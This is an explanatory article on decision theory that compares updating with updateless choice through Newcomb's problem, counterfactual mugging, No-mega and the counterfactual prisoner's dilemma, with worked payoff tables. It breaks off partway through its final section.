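# Whether to update on a known chance outcome in decision problems that involve simulations

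## Prior, posterior and the condition under which they recommend the same act

Most rules in decision theory assume that an agent who learns something should take it into account when choosing, and in ordinary cases nobody disputes this. Suppose a fair coin has landed tails in full view, and a seller offers, for $10, a ticket that pays $30 if the coin landed heads. The ticket was worth $15 before the toss but is worth nothing now, so anyone who buys it because the odds used to be even loses $10.

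Some thought experiments call this habit into question. The agent typically knows how a chance event came out, and someone else has worked out what the agent would do on learning that result and has set the payoffs accordingly. In some of these problems, the act that looks best by the odds before the event differs from the one that looks best after it, and decision theorists disagree about which to perform. Writing both ways of choosing as formulas helps show why the ticket raises no such difficulty.

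### Two rules for choosing

An agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it assigns before it learns the outcome of a chance event. After making an observation, the agent *conditions* on it by dropping the possibilities the observation rules out and scaling up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to 1. The result is its *posterior*. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior probability of a state of the world s after an observation o as P(s | o) = P(s) × P(o | s) / P(o). For the coin, the prior is one half each for heads and tails, and the posterior after seeing tails is 0 for heads and 1 for tails.

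The usual recipe for a decision starts from there. The agent works out the expected utility of each act, meaning the average of its possible payoffs weighted by their posterior probabilities, and picks the act with the highest. A forum writer under the name AlephNeil set out this recipe in *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010) and called it naive decision theory. Statisticians use the same rule with losses in place of gains: MathWorld's *Bayes Decision Rule* has the decision maker choose the act with the lowest expected loss under the posterior. Write u(s, a) for the utility of act a in state s. The posterior rule is then: on observing o, choose the act a that maximises

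Σₛ P(s | o) · u(s, a)

Choosing this way is what *updating* means in this debate.

The other rule needs two more terms. A *branch* is one way the chance event could have come out, with everything that follows from it, so that s can also stand for a branch. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an act to each observation the agent might make. Call a policy π, and write π(o) for the act it assigns to observation o. The prior rule is: find the policy π that maximises

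Σₛ P(s) · u(s, π)

and then perform π(o), where o is what the agent has in fact observed. The winning policy is the *ex ante optimal policy*, the best one as judged before the event, and to act on it is what people mean by *not updating*.

The prior rule does not recommend buying the worthless ticket, though that phrase is easy to misread that way. If the seller makes the same offer whichever way the coin lands, the buyer has four possible policies.

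| Policy | Result if heads | Result if tails | Expected value by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy whatever the coin shows | +$20 | −$10 | +$5 |
| Buy only after heads | +$20 | $0 | +$10 |
| Buy only after tails | $0 | −$10 | −$5 |
| Never buy | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The best policy under the prior is to buy after heads and decline after tails, which is what an updating agent does. The foolish buyer mistakenly evaluates a single act by the prior odds, forgetting that a policy can depend on how the coin lands.

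### Why the rules usually agree

The agreement is no accident of the numbers. Assume that the agent's policy has no effect on the probabilities of the branches, and that each branch settles which observation the agent makes in it. Now add one condition: the payoff in each branch depends only on the act the agent takes on the observation it makes in that branch. In the ticket case the prior sum is then

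½ · u(heads, π(heads)) + ½ · u(tails, π(tails))

The instruction for heads appears only in the first term and the instruction for tails only in the second, so the agent can choose each without regard to the other. With more branches, collect all those in which the agent makes the same observation. Within such a group P(s) equals P(o) × P(s | o), and the prior sum becomes

Σₒ P(o) · [ Σₛ P(s | o) · u(s, π(o)) ]

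Each pair of square brackets contains the posterior rule's sum for one observation. For any observation that can occur, the factor P(o) is a positive constant, so multiplying by it doesn't change which act has the highest value. The agent therefore maximises the whole expression by maximising each bracket separately, which is the same as updating. Ties aside, the two rules recommend the same act.

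Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory in the forum post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), made the same point about computer programs. An agent that receives a given input can ignore any program that never gives it that input and does not otherwise depend on its output. Those programs contribute the same amount to expected utility whatever the agent does, so it does not need to set their probability to zero and rescale the others.

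Dai's post includes an example with an urn of five red and five white balls. Someone draws the balls one at a time, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red. Its score for the draw is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. The agent never conditions on the earlier draws. It looks for the function from histories to predictions that has the best average score over all the orders in which the balls could come out. That function is the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left. In the sample run, the agent states 0.5 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two, the same probabilities that conditioning on each draw would give.

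In *Just as Planned*, Zendejas Medina (2023) argues for conditioning from the premise that a coherent agent carries out certain plans made in advance, including practical ones.

### Predictors, and a quarrel that is not about updating

The agreement usually fails because of a *predictor*, a being that reliably forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast. Forum writers usually call it Omega. It may study the agent's character, or it may run a *simulation*, which means running the agent's own decision procedure to learn what the agent would choose. Some problems with a predictor, including the best known one, do not depend on whether the agent updates.

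Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version with definite odds. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

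*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the highest expected value, given that the agent chooses it. Given that the agent takes one box, the million is there with probability 0.99, so the expected value is $990,000. Given that the agent takes both, the expected value is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. A follower of EDT therefore takes one box.

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the rule to choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. The agent's choice cannot change what is in the box. If the box is full with probability p, taking only that box is worth $1,000,000 × p in expectation, and taking both is worth $1,000 more for any p. An agent who follows CDT therefore takes both, and usually leaves with $1,000 because the predictor can follow the same reasoning.

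Under *functional decision theory* (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, an agent chooses as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. An FDT agent also takes one box, with the same expected payoffs of $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two. It does so because the predictor has a working model of it, not because the act would be good news. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the model to calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum without affecting each other.

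Distinguishing FDT from EDT requires a case where the correlation between act and outcome doesn't come from a model of the agent. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. An agent following the standard formulation of EDT abstains, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion, whereas agents following CDT or FDT smoke.

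*Updateless decision theory* (UDT) treats the prior rule as a complete theory. The agent finds the policy that is best by the prior and does what it prescribes for the present observation. Dai's first version compared possible outputs for the one input the agent had received. In the revised version, the agent scores every complete mapping from inputs to outputs before it looks at its input, as the prior rule given above requires. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) gives formulas for the revised version.

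CDT disagrees with the other three theories about Newcomb's problem, even though the agent has nothing to update on. The agent sees the same closed box whether it is full or empty, so a policy specifies only one act, and choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act. The theories disagree about which consequences to attribute to that act.

Followers of CDT and EDT both update. In the equations that Yudkowsky and Soares give, they compute expected utility conditional on everything observed so far. A follower of FDT instead uses the observation to pick out which output of the decision procedure to treat as open. Ranking options by their causal effects does not require updating, however. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a variant of CDT that ranks policies by their causal effects and so does not update.

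### How a forecast ties one branch to another

Go back to the ticket, and suppose that the seller simulates the buyer before the toss. She runs the buyer's decision procedure on the input "the coin landed tails" and notes whether it buys. If the coin then lands heads, she pays a bonus or withholds it according to what she noted. The buyer's instruction for tails now affects the payoff after heads, and the prior sum is

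½ · u(heads, π(heads), π(tails)) + ½ · u(tails, π(tails))

This expression no longer splits into one term per observation, because π(tails) occurs in both terms. A buyer who has seen tails and updates keeps only the second term, while a buyer who follows the prior rule keeps both and so counts the effect of π(tails) on a branch that did not happen. Dai's post has a short program with this structure, in which the code for one result of the toss calls a prediction routine and passes it the agent's procedure and the other result.

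The seller could do the same with a good forecast instead of a simulation. Suppose she pays a bonus B after heads if she predicts that the buyer would buy after tails, and her prediction is right with probability q whether or not the buyer would. A buyer who would buy after tails gets the bonus after heads with probability q, and one who would not gets it with probability 1 − q. Being disposed to buy after tails is therefore worth (2q − 1) × B in the heads branch, which is 0.98 B at 99% accuracy and zero at 50%.

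AlephNeil draws such problems as trees. The naive recipe works if the player forgets nothing and either chance or the player's choice determines the path at every branching point. It can fail if the tree also has points where the path depends on the player's strategy for some situation, whether or not the player has yet carried out that strategy.

Under the derivation's assumptions, the two rules can recommend different acts only if there is a dependence between branches. Even then, the same act may be best under both rules if the bonus is small. The derivation also assumes that the toss alone determines what the agent sees, but in some problems the forecast helps determine it. The payoff can then depend on how the agent would respond to an observation it never makes, and the sum again can't be split into separate terms.

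A further difficulty is that using u(s, π) requires working out what would follow if a procedure gave an output it does not in fact give. Dai left this to an unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine". Yudkowsky and Soares say that discovering how outcomes depend on a procedure's output is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

When the rules conflict, as they do in a coin-toss problem called counterfactual mugging, updating can never do better than the prior rule as measured by the prior. An agent that always updates is itself following a policy, and the prior rule selects the best policy by that measure. Soares and Fallenstein conclude from this that choosing by policy is the better method. But the comparison uses odds from before the toss, and someone who has already seen tails can accept every step of it and still ask why they should act on those odds now. Before the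 toss, the same person might gladly *precommit*, that is, bind themselves to an act in advance. Decision theories differ on whether that gives an unbound agent a reason to perform the act afterwards.

### What the agent believes

An agent that has seen tails and follows the prior rule believes that the coin landed tails as firmly as anyone else would. If someone rewards it for accuracy, using a score like the one in Dai's urn problem, the ex ante optimal policy is to report tails with certainty after seeing tails, so the prior rule recommends stating the posterior. Benja Fallenstein, in the forum post *SUDT* (2014), holds that updating is the right way to form beliefs about the coin even in problems where, on Fallenstein's view, the updated probabilities lead to the wrong choice. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a related distinction between an agent's beliefs and the scenarios it imagines for each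 act, which they liken to notes on scratch paper. The agent builds these scenarios from its beliefs, but they are not further beliefs.

A reply to Fallenstein's post describes an agent that follows the prior rule but does not care what happens in branches that its observation rules out, and so gives every outcome in them the same utility. Those branches add a constant to the prior sum, so the agent chooses exactly as if it had updated. Fallenstein accepted this equivalence for counterfactual mugging but denied that most people's values are like that. An onlooker therefore could not tell from the choice alone whether such an agent had set the other branch's probability to zero or had stopped caring about it.

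## Paying after a coin toss that was lost: counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the standard example of a conflict between prior and posterior. Omega, a reliable predictor that never lies, has tossed a fair coin, and it landed tails. Omega tells an agent this and asks for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 after tails. The agent didn't know about the arrangement until after the toss, and paying will change nothing else in the world.

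The agent has a choice only after tails, so there are two policies to compare.

| Policy | Result if heads | Result if tails | Expected value by the prior | Expected value after seeing tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse after tails | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 under the prior probabilities. An agent that has updated on the toss gives heads a probability of zero, so it compares losing $100 with losing nothing.

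Omega need not be infallible. If its prediction is right with probability q, being disposed to pay is worth (2q − 1) × $10,000 after heads, as with the ticket seller's bonus. Judged by the prior, paying is better when half of that exceeds the expected loss of $50, which holds for any q above 0.505. The two rules therefore conflict even when Omega predicts only slightly better than chance, because an agent that updates refuses at any level of accuracy.

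In a postscript, Nesov rules out two reasons to pay, which are that Omega may come back and that another version of the agent is collecting the $10,000 somewhere. He stipulates that the deal is unique and that the agent will never see Omega again. He also makes the coin deterministic, to address the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible result of a quantum event happens in some world. If a quantum event had decided the toss, a believer in many worlds could think that paying $100 gets a real counterpart $10,000. Nesov's coin lands tails in nearly all of those worlds, and he tells the reader not to care about the exceptions. The prior of one half then reflects only what the agent did not know before the toss.

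A more everyday case from the comments on the post suggests how much these exclusions matter. A company is selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and only two tickets are left, one of them the winner. A homeowner is out, so his friend Bob buys one for him. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. Commenters were inclined to repay him, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when Bob bought it. But they also mentioned the long friendship and the wish that Bob would do the same again, and Nesov's postscript removes reasons of that sort. Another commenter noticed that the story lacks Omega's condition, because nobody had said that Bob would hand over a winning ticket only to a friend who would have paid for a losing one.

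The idea is older than Nesov's post. In 2007 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran described a problem he got from Josh von Korff, then a graduate student in physics at Berkeley. A traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day. The traveller may give the beggar a penny. The god gives the traveller a gold coin if and only if the traveller would have given a penny had they met a beggar instead. Von Korff's rule was to plan all future decisions to maximise expected utility as calculated now, and then stick to the plan, which means giving the penny. His version came two years before Nesov's, although a comment under Nesov's post says that Korff "reinvents" counterfactual mugging. It lacks Nesov's exclusions, since the meetings recur daily. Von Korff remarked that if people had no other way to get food, they would see the generous doing well and generosity would spread.

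### What the rival theories recommend

A follower of CDT refuses, because handing over $100 would only cause it to lose $100. A follower of EDT also refuses, although it takes one box in Newcomb's problem, where its choice is evidence about the unknown contents of a closed box. In counterfactual mugging, the agent already knows that the coin landed tails. Paying would still be evidence about what Omega predicted, but after tails no money depends on the prediction.

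An agent that follows UDT pays. Dai used counterfactual mugging as the first worked example in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, with heads as the losing side. His program starts the agent with $100 and runs once for each result of the toss. After heads, it subtracts $100 if the agent outputs "give", and after tails, it calls the prediction routine and adds $10,000 if the routine returns "give". If the routine is accurate, an agent that gives ends with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050, while an agent that refuses ends with $100 either way. The difference is the same $4,950. To calculate this, the agent has to examine the prediction routine and judge how closely the routine's result matches its own output. FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares define it, also doesn't update the prior, so an agent that follows it pays too.

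The theory Eliezer Yudkowsky had in 2009 did not solve counterfactual mugging. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, describes it as an extension of causal decision networks that represents the decision-maker as a computational process and allows for uncertainty about processes correlated with it. Its followers take one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperate in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve* (2009), he listed counterfactual mugging among the problems for which he had no general theory. His version raised the stakes to $1,000 and $1,000,000, which gives paying an expected value of $499,500 under the prior.

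Yudkowsky had no doubt that the agent should pay. He considered paying the only "reflectively consistent" answer, meaning that an agent able to rewrite itself would not want to change it. But he had no algorithm that produced this answer. His theory worked when the other party's decision was a function of the agent's own choice in the case at hand. When Omega asks for the money, the agent already knows that the million is lost, so a comparison of the available choices shows no gain from paying. Yudkowsky wanted to decide as if he did not know how the coin had landed and then carry out that decision while knowing it. But he had no formal way to say how a choice made in one state of knowledge should depend on the choice he would make in another. Dai's proposal, published less than a month later, removes the difficulty by never conditioning on the toss. Yudkowsky congratulated him on having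 perhaps solved one of the open problems, and found the consequences startling.

His argument for consistency depends on the agent expecting to meet many problems like this one, but Nesov's agent will meet only one, after the coin has been tossed.

### Precommitment and self-modification

Nearly everyone in the debate agrees that an agent who learns of the deal before the coin toss should precommit to paying. In one method Nesov describes, the agent signs a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if it refuses to pay Omega. After tails, it must choose between losing $100 and losing $1,000, so even an agent that updates on the toss will pay. If the contract is free, signing it before the toss has an expected value of $4,950.

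But the contract works by changing the payoffs, and Nesov's agent has not signed one. It would have signed to influence Omega's prediction, which it can no longer do after the toss. Critics of paying conclude that the agent would have had an excellent reason to sign but had no chance to, and that this does not show it should pay the $100 now.

One commenter argued for paying by appealing to the kind of person one wants to be. If Omega instead told you that it would have given you $10,000, but that it simulated you and you refused to pay, you would wish that you were someone who pays. The commenter reasoned that the two scenarios are equally likely, so you should want to be such a person, and a person who wants to do X whenever Y happens had better do X when Y happens. An objector replied that the scenarios are not equally likely, because Omega has already tossed the coin and the agent has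 lost. Another reader wondered how far the argument depends on human psychology. People form habits, so paying now may help make someone a payer. For an agent without habits, the argument's last step may be true only by definition, since an agent that doesn't pay isn't a payer.

The comparison with Newcomb's problem strengthens the critic's case. Someone who takes one box in that problem, as if by prior commitment, almost always gets a million dollars. In counterfactual mugging, someone who acts as if committed after the coin lands tails loses $100. Someone who refuses to pay can admit that this disposition would have cost them $10,000 if the coin had landed heads, while denying that it has cost them anything in the actual world.

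If a follower of CDT can rewrite its own decision procedure (self-modification) and expects to meet Omega, it has a causal reason to become an agent that pays, since the change will affect predictions that Omega has yet to make. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023), a forum post about what could move someone who isn't already updateless to act as if they were, calls the result "Son of CDT" and its evidential counterpart "Son of EDT". The agent uses its old theory one last time, to commit itself to the policy that is best according to that theory and the agent's beliefs at that moment.

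Son of CDT and Son of EDT can respond differently to the mugging. Suppose Omega makes its prediction on Monday, the agent rewrites itself on Tuesday without knowing the result of the toss, and Omega reports tails and asks for the money on Wednesday. On Tuesday, a follower of CDT can no longer influence the prediction, so a commitment to pay would lose it $50 in expectation and gain it nothing. It makes no such commitment, and Son of CDT refuses on Wednesday. For a follower of EDT, becoming a payer on Tuesday is good evidence that Omega predicted payment on Monday. The commitment is therefore worth $4,950 in expectation, and Son of EDT pays.

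Neither version helps an agent that is "born into" the problem, as the 2023 post puts it, with no chance to rewrite itself before it learns how the coin landed. Rewriting itself afterward gives it no reason to pay, because it would be choosing its commitment already knowing that the coin landed tails.

A comment under Dai's post proposes that such an agent use its creator's prior, by doing whatever the creator would have written into a giant table of ideal responses, one for each possible input. A creator who writes the table before the toss will enter "give $100", and the agent can follow that entry even if it is first switched on after the coin lands tails. A reader jokingly called this "pass the buck" decision theory. The name is partly apt, because the reason to pay lies with the creator, and a creator who already knew that the coin had landed tails would have written "don't pay".

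UDT has the same limit, because its recommendation depends on the agent's prior. If that prior gives heads a probability h, paying is better when h × $10,000 exceeds (1 − h) × $100, which requires h to be above about 0.0099. An agent that starts out certain of tails therefore refuses to pay, even though it never updates. Anyone who thinks it should pay must explain why it should use the coin's odds when it never doubted the result.

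### Binding and resolute choice

Philosophers were arguing about plans of this kind before anyone posted about Omega. They call the general problem *dynamic inconsistency*, which occurs when an agent judges a plan best but later prefers to depart from it, even though its values haven't changed and it has learned nothing the plan didn't allow for. An updating agent that hears of Nesov's deal before the toss wants to pay if the coin lands tails, but once it does, the agent prefers to keep the money.

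*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003, published in *Mind* in 2004) defends the later self in cases where the damage is much worse. In one of its puzzles, God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. As the man leaves Hell, God offers two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell, and repeats the offer every evening. Each deal is a good one, so the man accepts them all and never gets out of Hell. Arntzenius and colleagues don't call him irrational. They argue that people face single decisions at particular times, and that someone whose every choice is rational can't be faulted for irrationality. The man lacks the power to *bind* himself, their word for precommitment. On this view, an agent that refuses to pay Omega has not reasoned badly, even if it would have bound itself to pay had it known in advance.

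Other philosophers think that an agent can keep to a plan without any such device. Edward McClennen's *resolute choice* (1990) has the agent carry out the plan it judged best at the outset because it adopted that plan. David Gauthier argued in 1994 that an agent should continue with a plan only while it expects to do better by continuing than if it had never adopted the plan. If an agent had planned to pay in Nesov's case, McClennen's view would have it pay after tails, but Gauthier's would have it abandon the plan, because paying would leave it $100 worse off than if it had never had one. Nesov's agent, however, learned of the deal too late to make a plan, so it has none to carry out. To end up paying, it would have to honour a plan that it never made but would have made, which is what the prior rule requires.

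In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) takes from Arntzenius and colleagues the principle that a counterintuitive result is not a mark against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He calls this the Binding Principle. He notes that binding could mean having extra acts available, each of which takes the agent straight to the outcome of a complete strategy, or having exceptional willpower and so always doing what one planned. Willpower doesn't help an agent that always follows standard decision theory, because such an agent can only carry out plans made up of steps that the theory would recommend anyway. The extra acts do help, and the Binding Principle concerns binding in that sense.

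The principle only partly protects an updating theory against counterfactual mugging. An agent that has the extra acts and is warned before Omega makes its prediction binds itself to pay and expects $4,950. But Meacham considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor made her prediction before the agent was born. Binding itself cannot influence that prediction, so a follower of CDT still takes both boxes and gets only $1,000. If Omega also made its prediction before the agent was born, a follower of CDT has no causal reason to bind itself to pay. A follower of EDT may still have an evidential reason, as on the Tuesday in the earlier example.

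Meacham rejects the principle. Others had appealed to a similar principle about mixed acts, in which the agent leaves its choice to a random device. He thinks both are open to the same kind of objection. If he is right, a defender of CDT or EDT cannot dismiss an awkward case by saying that the agent should have been able to bind itself. One test that then counts is whether a rule is *self-recommending*, a notion he takes from Brian Skyrms. A rule passes if, when the agent uses it to compare whole strategies, the strategy of following the rule is among the best. Meacham applies the test only to agents who expect to condition on what they learn, keep their values and follow the rule. Before the toss, CDT and EDT both fail the test in counterfactual mugging, because each ranks the strategy of paying above its own strategy of refusing.

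Showing that a decision rule is defective does not by itself give an agent a reason to hand over $100. *Rationality and Success* (Greene 2013) examines how well agents can expect to do if they follow standard decision theory, under which they privilege their perspective at the time of decision. A defender of that theory can accept that agents who pay expect to do better as judged before the toss, and still hold that an agent must decide from its perspective after the toss.

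Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, adds that an agent that has bound itself no longer decides anything when the moment comes, because it has turned its future self into an automaton that blindly executes the plan. So an ideally rational agent might take one box in Newcomb's problem, or pay Omega, without ever having rationally decided to do so. That is a serious problem for the argument from precommitment, which was supposed to show that paying is the right decision after tails. If Schwarz is right, the only rational decision in the story is the earlier one to bind oneself, and Nesov's agent never had the chance to make it.

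An agent that doesn't know the deal is coming might still bind itself in advance by becoming disposed to pay in any problem of this kind. Wolfgang Spohn has recommended this approach for Newcomb's problem. Schwarz points out that the agent might then deliberately choose whatever acts successful agents are disposed to perform, rather than follow its disposition blindly, which leads to theories such as FDT. These approaches help only an agent that bound itself before the toss or already follows such a theory.

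### Caring about the branch that did not happen

Commitment is one of the four motivations that the 2023 post distinguishes. Another is direct concern for what happens in the other branch. An agent may know that the coin landed tails and still want things to go well in the world where it landed heads. If it values a dollar there as much as a dollar here, it will give up $100 here for $10,000 there. Such an agent can follow EDT and pay without modifying itself, since its paying is evidence about what Omega does in the other world. A CDT agent with the same values refuses, because its actions have no causal influence there.

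This motivation can apply to an agent born into the problem, as long as the agent gives enough credence to a world in which it was born into the heads branch. But Nesov's postscript rules out the most natural reason to care about that other world, which is that it exists. The agent would have to care about a world it believes is not real. Some agents may have such values, but it is easy to imagine one that doesn't, and nothing in the argument shows that such an agent makes a mistake by keeping its $100.

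A third reason to pay is that the agent may be the simulation Omega runs to make its prediction, so its answer could earn the $10,000 in the real world. This can persuade even a follower of CDT who was born into the problem. But this reasoning changes what the agent believes about its situation, and Nesov's Omega has told it plainly that the toss is over.

The remaining motivation for UDT is a process of elimination. Someone rejects CDT because it recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, rejects EDT because of some other case, and is left with UDT. According to the 2023 post, most of this argument's force comes from doubts about the rules for self-locating belief, which the updating theories have to rely on. An agent could reason this way at any time, including after tails. But UDT doesn't specify which prior to use, and an agent that has always known the result can't tell whether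 to pay without knowing that.

### Whether "best on average" assumes its conclusion

The simplest argument for paying is that payers do better on average. Critics reply that the average includes the heads branch, and that the dispute is over whether to count it.

Defenders answer that the critic's measure is no more neutral, because scoring policies only in the tails branch assumes that one should update. To break the tie, they suggest choosing a rule from the position of someone studying decision theory, who is working out how to reason in cases they may face later. Nobody who reads Nesov's post has seen the coin land, so both results are still open to them, and a rule chosen for its expected value will require paying. The story also only makes sense if both results were possible, because without the chance of heads, Omega would be a stranger asking for $100 for no reason.

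This is a convincing argument for adopting a policy towards future muggings, and most critics accept it. They say the difficult case is a mugging that has already begun. An agent that has never thought about decision theory can meet Omega after the coin lands tails, with no earlier reflection to be faithful to. Some defenders reply that every agent has to learn, and that an agent that refuses a few muggings before it settles on paying has made only a few mistakes. But Nesov's agent faces exactly one mugging, so defenders who give this reply come close to conceding that it may refuse. This deadlock is partly why some writers turned to a version in which payers gain whichever way the coin lands.

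Nesov ends his post by asking whether paying for a purely counterfactual benefit is an example of winning. The slogan that rational agents should win does not help either side, because each can claim to win by its own standard. Paying is the better policy when judged before the toss, but after a lost toss, an agent who refuses to pay has $100 more than one who pays.

An agent that is unsure which of the two rules is correct may have a practical reason to pay. Let c be its credence in the prior rule. If it weights the stakes under each rule by its credence in that rule, it should pay when c × $4,950 exceeds (1 − c) × $100, which holds when c is above about 0.02. This calculation assumes that a dollar under one rule can be compared with a dollar under the other. Even if it can, the argument is about hedging between the rules, so it gives no reason to pay to an agent certain that updating is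 correct.

Some commenters tested whether they would still comply if Omega demanded something horrible instead of money. In one variant, Omega asks the agent to murder fifteen people after tails, and would have explained the secrets of friendly artificial general intelligence after heads. One commenter replied that anyone who seems to face this choice is more likely to have gone insane than to have met Omega. Another called this a dodge and asked what the agent should do if it is sane. The prior rule has no exception for horrible demands, so under that rule the agent should commit the murders if the prize is large enough by its own values. People who would readily hand over $100 but balk at the murders may not fully trust Omega, or may not fully accept the rule.

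### No-mega, who rewards refusal

Nesov's calculation includes only one predictor. A commenter called Caspian added a second, No-mega, which is as honest and reliable as Omega. No-mega doesn't ask the agent anything or offer it a choice. It predicts what the agent would have done if Omega had asked it for $100 and it had never met No-mega, then gives the agent $10,000 if it would have refused and nothing if it would have paid.

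Caspian then described a magic box with a number p written on it. When the agent opens the box, No-mega comes out with probability p. Otherwise Omega comes out, tosses its coin and plays the usual game. An agent with the policy of paying Omega expects $4,950 × (1 − p), and one with the policy of refusing expects $10,000 × p. It is better to pay when

4,950(1 − p) > 10,000p

which means when p is below 4,950/14,950, or about 0.33. (The commenter who first worked this out used a price of $1,000 and got 9/29, or about 0.31.) No-mega does not have to be the likelier visitor to make refusal the better policy. It is enough for it to be about half as likely as Omega, because No-mega rewards refusers every time it appears and Omega rewards payers only after heads.

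Once Omega has stepped out of the box, the agent knows that No-mega did not. One commenter thought the agent could therefore set the probability of Omega to about 1 and ignore No-mega. Another objected that this is updating, which a follower of UDT is not supposed to do. The calculations for p = ½ show that it makes a large difference whether the agent uses the probabilities from before or after Omega appears.

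| When the agent works out the sum | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before opening the box | $2,475 | $5,000 | Refuse |
| After Omega appears, before the result of the toss | $4,950 | $0 | Pay |
| After tails | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |

An agent that pays at p = ½ has updated on Omega's arrival, which rules out No-mega, but not on the coin landing tails, which rules out heads. It needs a reason to update on one and not the other. If it applies the prior rule consistently, it uses the value of p from before it opened the box, and refuses to pay. Nesov's original story has no box and no number, so the agent must use whatever odds it gave to such beings before it met one. Nesov reaches his figure of $4,950 by assuming that the agent is already in Omega's game.

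There are arguments that No-mega hardly matters. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that it depends on whether No-mega asks what he would do if he knew about No-mega or what he would do if he didn't. A follower of UDT who knows about No-mega can take it into account and refuse Omega when p is high. Another commenter invented MetaOmega, which pays $10,000 to those whom No-mega would leave with nothing. Let w, n and m be the prior probabilities of meeting Omega, No-mega and MetaOmega. Paying is then the better policy when 4,950w + 10,000m exceeds 10,000n. If n and m are equal, they cancel, and any chance of meeting Omega favours paying. The decision therefore depends largely on whether the agent has reason to think that predictors that reward refusal are more common than predictors that reward payment. The commenter who had objected to the updating came to accept that the possibility of meeting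 No-mega counts even when the meeting does not happen, and complained that the usual explanations of why UDT pays leave out this dependence on p.

Schwarz describes a close parallel, which he calls Newcomb's Revenge. A demon works out what the agent would do in Newcomb's problem, and puts a million dollars in an opaque box only if the agent would take both boxes there. A second, transparent box holds $1,000. Everyone should take both boxes in the new problem, but agents disposed to take both in Newcomb's problem leave with $1,001,000, while those disposed to take one leave with $1,000. Schwarz sees no reason to think Newcomb's Revenge is more far-fetched than the original, and concludes that nobody can say which disposition does better without more information about the world. A reader of his post disagreed, arguing that people often reward those they judge trustworthy, while demons of this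 sort are rare.

Defenders of FDT may object that such a demon is unfair because it rewards agents for what they would do in some other problem. But someone who defends paying Omega can't easily make this objection, because after heads, Omega also decides whether to pay the $10,000 based on what the agent would do in a situation the agent is not in.

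## A version in which payers gain whichever way the coin lands

In December 2019, LessWrong users Chris Leong and cousin_it independently thought of a game in which an agent that pays Omega can profit in the branch where it pays. The forum's wiki calls it the *counterfactual prisoner's dilemma* in its entry *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, again a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin, tells the agent the result and asks for $100 whichever way the coin landed. It then pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid if told the opposite result.

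A policy for this game needs an instruction for each result, so there are four.

| Policy | Result if heads | Result if tails | Expected value by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | +$9,900 | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Pay on tails only | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Pay on neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An instruction to pay after heads costs $100 if the coin lands heads and earns $10,000 if it lands tails. An instruction to pay after tails costs $100 if the coin lands tails and earns $10,000 if it lands heads. The game therefore combines two counterfactual muggings, each with an expected value of $4,950 under the prior, the same as the original.

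If Omega predicts correctly only with probability q, an agent that always pays expects q × $10,000 − $100 in either branch, and one that never pays expects (1 − q) × $10,000. Paying has the higher expected value when q is above 0.505, the same threshold as in the original problem. Payers then do better only on average within each branch, because Omega will misjudge some payers, who lose $100, and some refusers, who get $10,000 without paying.

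### A gain in the branch that happened

In Nesov's problem, an agent that refuses to pay can answer that payers gain only in a branch that did not happen. This answer fails in the new game. If the coin has landed heads, an agent that always pays has $9,900 and one that never pays has nothing. We can see that the payer is better off without averaging over the two branches or caring what happens after tails.

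When proposing the game, cousin_it mentioned being unable to think of an opposite case, where an agent that cares only about its own branch is certain to get more. No-mega, who pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega, seems to provide one, but it rewards agents for what they would do in a different game, whereas Omega here rewards them for what they would do in this one.

### Why refusing is still $100 better

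The agent's choice after heads cannot causally affect what it would have done after tails. If the prediction is fixed, the payoffs after either result are these.

| | Omega predicts payment on the other result | Omega predicts refusal on the other result |
|---|---|---|
| Pay now | +$9,900 | −$100 |
| Refuse now | +$10,000 | $0 |

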